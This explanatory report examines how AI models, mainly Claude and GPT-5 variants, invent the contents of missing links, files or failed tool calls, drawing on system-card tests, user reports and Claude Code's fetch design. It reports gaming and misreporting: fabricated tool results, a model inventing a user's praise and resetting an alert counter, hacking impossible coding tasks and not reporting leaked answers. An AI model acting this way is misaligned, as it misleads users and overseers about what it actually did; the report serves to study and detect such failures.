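In another test in the same card, Anthropic asked models exactly how to run a command-line program they had not seen in training. The models had no tools to look it up, so the right answer was to admit not knowing, and Mythos 5 did so every time. This supports the doubt, raised by Lindsey and colleagues' work, that recognising an unfamiliar subject may not help a model notice a missing document.

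In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic extended the warning about missing images to files. The prompt and the card are both dated 9 June. Anthropic has not connected this change to the test, but it would make sense as a quick fix. In the card's summary, Anthropic says it used the app's system prompt this way for a different problem, some weaker responses to conversations about suicide and self-harm, while it worked on a remedy in training.

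### From a fixed test to a broad audit

In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic dropped the two sets of 500 prompts from the honesty section. It still measured input hallucination, but as one of several dozen scores in what it calls an automated behavioral audit. Across about 3,200 sessions, one AI model set up scenarios and played the user, and another read the conversations and scored Opus 5's behaviour.

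The audit covers many more situations than the fixed test, but its scores are harder to interpret. The judge scores every session for input hallucination, including those where nothing is missing, so the average depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. According to *Section 4a*, another outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, the models in that earlier audit scored between about 1.3 and 1.6 on a ten-point scale, and Mythos Preview scored lowest. A gap of 0.3 doesn't show what share of missing attachments Claude would invent. Anthropic recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

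On that basis, the results have been mixed. Opus 5 behaved better than Mythos 5 on most of the audit's measures, but input hallucination was one of the few exceptions. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that, in an audit of about 4,100 sessions, the new model was less likely to hallucinate inputs than previous models.

In a less technical account of later models on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of the audit's eight kinds of misleading behaviour, all except dodging sensitive political or social questions. Input hallucination is probably one of the eight, because Anthropic placed it under "Misleading users" in the Opus 5 card. If so, Sonnet 5.5 improved on it. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5.5 on most of the eight.

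| Model card | Test with 500 prompts of each kind | Result for input hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | Lowest rate on both sets among the models compared |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Yes, renamed | Best on missing tools; about level with the leaders on missing material |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes | Clearly worse than recent models on missing material |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Not in the honesty section | An exception to its general lead over Mythos 5 in the audit |
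| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Not in the honesty section | Less likely than previous models in the audit |

Fable 5.1's result is encouraging, but the test method changed, so the result can't be compared directly with Mythos 5's 18 percent. This makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic has fully reversed the June setback.

### Invented inputs in training and everyday work

Other parts of the cards show that the problem also arises outside tests designed to provoke it. For Opus 5, Anthropic used AI models to review summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes. The review found that Claude made up missing inputs in some cases instead of pointing out that they were missing, and made up the contents of files in others. People who tried Opus 5 before its release also complained that it made overconfident, unsupported claims, sometimes based on fabricated data, and often retracted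 them dramatically.

In one of the training examples, a user asked Claude to solve a picture puzzle about a cube unfolded into a flat shape. In its private reasoning, Claude noted that it had no clear view of the shape and guessed B because that was the usual answer to this kind of puzzle. Its reply began "Looking at the net" and explained how the diagonals met at the edges. Anthropic does not say whether the picture was missing or just hard to read, but in either case Claude presented a guess based on similar puzzles as something it had seen. Claude can invent a summary of a news article in much the same way.

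During internal use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic asked Claude to count how many alerts in a row had gone without a human response. Claude invented a message saying "well done Claude!" from a user whose name it also made up, then reset the counter. Anthropic classes this with other erratic but fairly harmless behaviours that it found in fewer than 0.001 percent of completions. That figure covers work very different from answering someone who has pasted a link.

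### How these tests differ from a pasted link

The prompt types that Anthropic lists for the 500-prompt sets don't include requests to read a pasted link. The closest are requests to read a file without a file tool and requests about a missing attachment. With web search off, a request to summarise a link combines the two problems, because Claude has neither the article nor a tool to get it. Multiplying or adding the two error rates would not give a valid rate for links, since a model that detects either problem may well avoid inventing the article.

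Claude may also be more likely to invent the contents of a link than those of the missing material in most of these prompts, because an address like the Eastmere one gives many more clues than "the attached lease" does. An attachment called `tram-line-approved-despite-cost-fears.pdf` would give nearly as many, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of its prompts include such descriptive names. Testing the same missing article with a headline in the address and then with only a number would show how much the clues matter.

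The wording of the request may matter as well. In a separate test, Anthropic asks models about things that don't exist, such as made-up theories. It first asks whether the thing exists, then, in a separate question, assumes it does and asks how people usually apply it. Mythos Preview rejected 80 percent of the false premises both times. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Opus 4.6 rejected 76 percent and Haiku 4.5 rejected 57 percent.

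People who paste a link usually ask for its main points, which assumes that Claude can open it. A model could therefore answer correctly when asked about its abilities and still go along with that assumption when asked for a summary.

Anthropic found a much larger drop in a test of whether Claude admits to being an AI when a developer has told it to play a human. Mythos 5 told the truth in 99 percent of the original cases, where users typically asked directly, but in only 58 percent of cases in a harder version, where users asked things like whether it could meet them in person. However, Anthropic also strengthened the developer's instructions in the harder version, so the less direct questions may explain only part of the drop.

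The missing-tool test also differs from the apps in the tools Claude has. In the test, Claude has no relevant tool and has not been told that it has any tools. In the apps, Claude may still have other tools when web search is off. Seeing these tools could help Claude notice that none of them opens web pages, or it could lead Claude to overestimate what it can do.

Anthropic also doesn't say in its account of the 500-prompt test whether the models had the app's system prompt. If they didn't, the results apply more to developers using Claude without a system prompt than to people using the app. This matters particularly for missing attachments, because recent versions of the app's prompt include a warning about them.

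### Lying under pressure is a different problem

Anthropic's cards also report results from MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge). Like the tests of missing inputs, MASK concerns honesty, but it measures whether a model will contradict its own belief under pressure. The test establishes what the model believes about something, then a user or a system prompt pushes it to assert the opposite, and the model fails if it does so.

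When Claude invents a summary of the Eastmere article, it has failed to recognise, or to mention, that the text is missing. The summary need not contradict anything Claude believes about what the article reports, because Claude has never seen the article.

A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Opus 4.5 tied for the best MASK score in the Mythos Preview card, at 95.4 percent, but it faked the use of a missing tool on 65 percent of the prompts in the other test. Fable 5.1 showed the opposite pattern. Anthropic found it less likely to hallucinate inputs than its predecessors but less honest under pressure than recent models, particularly when a system prompt asked it to assert something false that it judged fairly harmless.

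The boundary isn't always sharp. If a developer instructed Claude to pretend it had read every linked article, and Claude knew it had not, an invented summary would also be a lie under pressure. Anthropic has also changed how it classifies such cases. The Opus 4.8 card related honesty under pressure to "situational hallucinations", which are mistakes about the model's own circumstances. The Fable 5 card, two weeks later, grouped pressure to lie with mistakes about facts.

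Sharing a link in an ordinary chat usually involves no such pressure, so neither a good nor a poor MASK score reliably predicts whether Claude will notice that a page is missing.

### How much can a line in the prompt help?

No one has measured the effect of the link instruction in 2024, but Anthropic has tested other models with and without particular instructions. These comparisons give some idea of what a line in a system prompt can do.

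Anthropic's Transparency Hub compares results from the API, without added instructions, to results from the app. Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other political viewpoints 41.4 percent of the time through the API and 60.2 percent in the app, where the system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed. For Sonnet 5, the increase was smaller, from 45.7 to 52.9 percent.

Results aren't always better with the app's system prompt, though. Haiku 4.5 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 93 percent of long test conversations about elections through the API, and in 87 percent in the app. Because a system prompt contains many instructions, comparing the whole prompt with no prompt can't show what any one line does.

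A test with impossible programming problems is a closer parallel to the link instruction. In both cases, the honest response is for Claude to admit that it can't do what the user asked. The temptation is to "hack" the problem with a trick that makes the work appear to succeed. *Section 4a* gives the rates of hacking with and without an instruction against it.

| Model | Hacked without the instruction | Hacked with the instruction |
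|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The instruction cut the rate by almost half for Mythos Preview, but by only a sixth for Opus 4.6. The link instruction, which was nearly the same for Opus 3, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5, may also have worked better in some of those models than in others.

Claude can fail fairly often to follow even a plain request for honesty. In one internal test, Anthropic left answers to problems where Claude could find them by accident, and in some runs the system prompt asked Claude to report any it saw. Mythos 5 failed to report them in about a quarter of those runs. Reporting a leaked answer is harder than asking for a missing article, because Claude has to volunteer something that reflects badly on its work. But the result fits Askell's description of a system prompt as a nudge. It is reasonable to think that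 the link instruction reduced the number of invented summaries in 2024, but unlikely that it stopped them altogether.

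## When a page fails to load, or loads only in part, what does Claude report?

In May 2024 Nilay Patel, editor of the technology site The Verge, pasted the address of one of his articles into ChatGPT and asked for a summary. The model, GPT-4o, made up the entire summary. ChatGPT had a browsing tool by then, but The Verge's robots.txt file barred that tool by name from the whole site. Willison thought ChatGPT should clearly have replied that it couldn't access the page.

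It is unclear from the published account whether ChatGPT tried the address and was refused or never tried it. Either way, a general statement about links would have been a poor fix, because the model needed information about what had happened to one particular page.

Claude can be in the same position whenever it has a fetch tool. Three situations can each end in invented contents:

| Situation | What reaches Claude | How the reply can go wrong |
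|---|---|---|
| The fetch fails | An error, or nothing | Claude describes the page from its address |
| Only part of the page arrives | Shortened text, an empty outline, or a summary | Claude fills in the rest, or wrongly reports that the page doesn't mention something |
| The whole page arrives | The full text | Claude gets a detail wrong or adds one |

If the Eastmere newspaper blocks the fetch, Claude has only the words in the address, as it did in 2024. If only the top half of the article loads, an invented ending may be more convincing, because the first facts the user checks will be right. Even with the whole article in its context, Claude can still write that the vote was nine to three when it was nine to four. Telling Claude that it can open links doesn't help it work out which of these cases it is in, or whether anything has gone wrong, because the statement is true either way.

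### OpenAI's tests with a broken browser

OpenAI later trained GPT-5's reasoning model on this kind of failure. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), earlier models would make up information when a tool was unreliable. OpenAI therefore disabled the tools in some training tasks, or made them return error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task.

In a test with broken browsing tools, OpenAI classed 61 percent of o3's replies as deceptive, compared with 11 percent for its successor. OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. A summary that implied the model had read a page that never loaded would fit that definition.

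OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes a test of the same kind, in which the questions require browsing but every call to the browsing tool returns an error. The table combines the December results with those from August.

| Share of replies classed as deceptive | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
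| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% or 88.8% |
| Real conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI may have changed the tests between the two cards, so small differences between their results mean little. After the big drop from o3, the rate with a broken browser stayed at about one in ten. It could be higher on less familiar tasks, since OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks very similar to the tests.

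OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts with missing images and reported separate results for prompts with strict rules about the answer's format and for more lenient ones. Under strict rules, such as an instruction to output only an integer, the model was much more likely to invent an answer. OpenAI concluded that it was prioritizing the format over admitting that it couldn't answer. The same could easily happen with a link if someone asks for "just the vote count, nothing else", which leaves no room to say that the page didn't load.

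The figures for real conversations cover many kinds of behaviour, including lying about what a tool returned and making up citations. They come from an automated monitor that reads the model's private reasoning. For the August card, OpenAI checked the monitor on conversations it had already labelled. About one in five of the monitor's alarms was false, and it missed about one in six deceptive replies.

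OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a check on a later model, using recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in each conversation, then labelled the results automatically. Failed fetches should be about as common in this sample as in ordinary use, whereas every fetch fails in the broken-browser test. But OpenAI acknowledges that the original circumstances are difficult to reconstruct faithfully.

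None of these rates can be applied to Claude. Anthropic's two sets of 500 prompts come closest, but they cover requests where the tool or material was missing from the start, not ones where a tool exists and then fails. In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but that judgement covers too many kinds of behaviour to show how often Claude misreports a failed fetch.

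### How Claude Code reads a page through a second model

In Claude Code, Claude usually doesn't see the page it fetches. A September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Tools reference* explains how the WebFetch tool works. Claude supplies an address and a prompt describing what it wants from the page. The tool downloads the page, converts it to Markdown and, if the text is long, cuts it off at a fixed number of characters. A small, fast model then reads the remaining text and answers the prompt, and Claude usually receives only that answer.

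*Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, an outside analysis from October 2025, puts the cut-off at 100 kilobytes and identifies the small model as Claude Haiku 3.5, which was limited in how much it could quote word for word. The analysis defends the design as a practical compromise that keeps costs down and gives malicious text on a page less chance to influence the main model.

Anthropic calls the tool "lossy by design". If Claude asks what the council decided about the tram line, the small model may return only that the council approved it, and leave out the paragraph on when work will start. If the user then asks about the starting date, Claude might answer that the article doesn't give one. Anthropic warns that a result describing something as missing from a page may only mean that the prompt didn't ask about it. It advises having Claude fetch the page again with a more specific prompt, or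 download the unprocessed page with the command-line program curl.

The limit on quotation also creates a risk of false quotes. Claude may have only a paraphrase when the user wants the exact words, and it could mistakenly put that paraphrase in quotation marks.

By December 2026, according to Anthropic, users signed in with a Claude account on a recent version had a helper called the web-fetch subagent. Claude gives the subagent an address and a question. The subagent, which runs by default on one of Anthropic's small Haiku models, fetches and reads the page, then sends back an answer. Claude sees only that answer, so it would have little chance of noticing if the subagent had received an error and guessed.

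A failed fetch can also look like a successful one. Before version 2.1.212 of Claude Code, when the small model's server was overloaded, Claude could receive the error message as though it were the page's content. When an address redirects to a different site, WebFetch returns a short text naming both addresses, and Claude must make a second request to get the page. In tests by rhyannonjoy, the code that controls a page's appearance filled all the space Claude Code allowed for content, which would have left none for the article.

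Claude Code shows more clearly when it has cut short a long file on the user's own computer. If a whole file exceeds the token limit, Claude gets the first part with a notice marked "PARTIAL view", which states how much Claude received and explains how to read the rest. Anthropic's September reference doesn't mention a similar notice for web pages that the software has cut short.

The forum thread *Continuing without info from webpage* describes a case in which the AI agent in Cursor, another company's coding tool, carried on without mentioning that a page had arrived nearly empty. The user had linked to a ChatGPT conversation, and Cursor's fetch tool retrieved almost none of it because scripts load the text. The reply to the user's report treated the empty page as a known limitation and the agent's silence as "the real bug". It suggested copying the text and pasting it into the chat.

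This risk is lower when a user pastes a link into the ordinary Claude chat app. Anthropic's web fetch tool for developers puts the page's own text into Claude's context, and the apps appear to do the same, judging by how much of a free user's allowance a long article uses. Pages can still arrive incomplete in the apps, but Claude normally doesn't work from a second model's summary, which it could misunderstand.

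### Reports of invented tool output in Opus 4.8

In late May and June 2026, users of Claude Code complained that Claude Opus 4.8 was describing results that its tools had never produced. The most detailed summary of their reports is *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* by yurukusa (2026), a heavy Claude Code user who sells a $19 handbook on such failures and so has a financial interest in the subject.

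Many of the cases began with several tool calls running at once. When one call failed, Claude Code cancelled the others, which returned either nothing or a cancellation notice. Opus 4.8 sometimes reported the output it had expected instead of what came back. In one GitHub report, it also made up an instruction from the user. In another, Claude announced results before the tasks had finished.

A second article, *Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week* (Yurukusa, 2026), describes a user who asked about flight prices. Claude quoted $891 per person before the search had returned anything. The search then returned a price of about $645, so the invented one was 38 percent too high. Some users also reported that Claude recognised the habit, promised not to repeat it, and did it again in its next turn.

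The best evidence in these reports comes from Claude Code's logs. They record every tool call, so users can establish whether a tool ran without relying on Claude's account. On 10 June one user found that Claude had claimed to run a tool when the log contained no such call. Two days later another reported that Claude claimed to have published a software release and edited files, again with no matching calls in the log.

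These reports are second-hand and can't show how common the problem was. The GitHub report about cancelled calls had 15 reactions on 3 June, but reactions measure interest, not frequency. None of the cases involves a pasted link. They are still relevant because Opus 4.8 had just achieved the lowest rate of any model on Anthropic's missing-tool test. Evidently a model can be good at recognising when it lacks a tool and still invent the output of a tool it has.

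A plausible reason is that, in the text Claude has seen, a result nearly always follows a tool call. So after Claude makes a call, output of the expected kind is a very likely continuation, much as a summary is after a request for one. An empty result breaks this pattern without showing what went wrong.

An empty result can also be correct. In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, therealjhuber asked Claude for a handoff document for a new session and told it to include no hallucinations. Claude wrote in it that a command had returned a long run of consecutive numbers starting at 404, when the command had returned an empty list. Earlier in the same work, the user had made a real decision because of a security incident that Claude had invented.

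An explicit ban on hallucinations had not prevented the false detail in the document, but Claude noticed it when it reread the text. This is only one case, and Claude could have missed other mistakes in the same rereading.

### When the page loads and the reply is still wrong

A successful fetch doesn't guarantee an accurate reply. *AI Web Research Has a Fact-Checking Problem* describes an AI tool that fetched a software company's pricing page and reported a price of $3 a month instead of $26. The tool got the product, page and features right, and the author warns that such correct details make a wrong number more believable. The author didn't know the cause. A small model that read the page for the main model could have introduced the error, or the main model could have misread the text.

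Sometimes Claude accurately reports an outdated copy of the page. In Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, the writer asked about size limits in Slack. Claude insisted that the official documentation gave 101 rows and 10,000 characters, but the live page gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Switching to other Claude models and repeating the research didn't help. The writer concluded that the fetch tool had most likely supplied a copy stored before Slack raised the limits. If so, Claude hadn't invented anything, and asking it to check again would have produced the same text.

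This complicates any benchmark that compares Claude's claims with the pages it cites. A tester who looked only at the live Slack page would count Claude's answer as a fabrication. To tell a misreading from an outdated copy, the tester must save the text Claude received and compare the claim with both versions. The tester must also record which passage Claude cited, because a claim can be true and still not appear on the page Claude cites for it.

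OpenAI's factual accuracy tests use a grading model with web access to check whether the claims in a reply are true, wherever they came from. A model could therefore do well on these tests and still attribute a true statement to a page that doesn't contain it. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had an error rate below 1 percent in each of five subject areas, including news and law. An earlier version of the grader agreed with human reviewers on 75 percent of claims.

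### One link or a long research task

The Patel case and the pricing and Slack examples are most relevant to a user who pastes a single link. That user knows which page is involved and can usually settle any doubt by opening it. The reports about Opus 4.8 apply more to long tasks, in which Claude makes many calls, some in parallel, and the user reads only the final answer.

Even a low error rate adds up over a long task. If a share f of fetches fail, and the model covers up a share d of those failures, the chance of at least one invented page in n fetches is

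1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

If 5 percent of fetches fail, as in the earlier example with 1,000 links, and d is 9.1 percent, OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the chance is about 0.5 percent for one link and 17 percent for a research task with 40 fetches. These numbers are only an illustration, because they treat the fetches as independent and use a rate from a test in which every browsing call failed. A model with 39 other sources may be less likely to make one up, but one invented source among 40 is also much harder to spot.

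Long tasks can also run out of searches. Claude Code allows 200 in an interactive session before the user has to raise the limit or wait. After that, each search appears on screen as a call that did nothing. Claude receives a notice to continue with what it has already gathered and, according to the December documentation, to mention this in its answer. If Claude leaves that out, the user may mistake a report based on half the planned research for a complete one.

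### What a reader can check

A user can first check whether Claude fetched the page at all. In Claude Code's terminal, one sign of a fetch is a permission prompt titled "Fetch" that mentions the web-fetch agent. The desktop app shows the fetch as a row that opens a separate pane. Asking Claude whether it read the page is much less reliable, because it can make up that answer too.

The user can then check what came back by pressing Ctrl+O in the terminal, which shows both the question Claude asked about the page and the answer it received. If the question was only about the council's decision, Claude has no basis for saying that the article leaves out the starting date. After a cancelled or failed call, yurukusa recommends running the command or reading the file again on its own, since Claude's recap may repeat what it made up.

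Quotations are the easiest to verify. Anthropic warns in *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* that Claude can display quotes that look authoritative but have no basis in fact. A reader can check one by opening the page in a browser and searching for four or five consecutive words from the quotation. If they aren't there, Claude may have paraphrased the page, quoted an older version of it, or invented the sentence.

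If there is no quotation, it helps to check a detail that the address doesn't reveal. For the Eastmere article, finding the words "tram line" on the page proves very little because they are in the link, so the number of votes, the price or a councillor's name is a better test.
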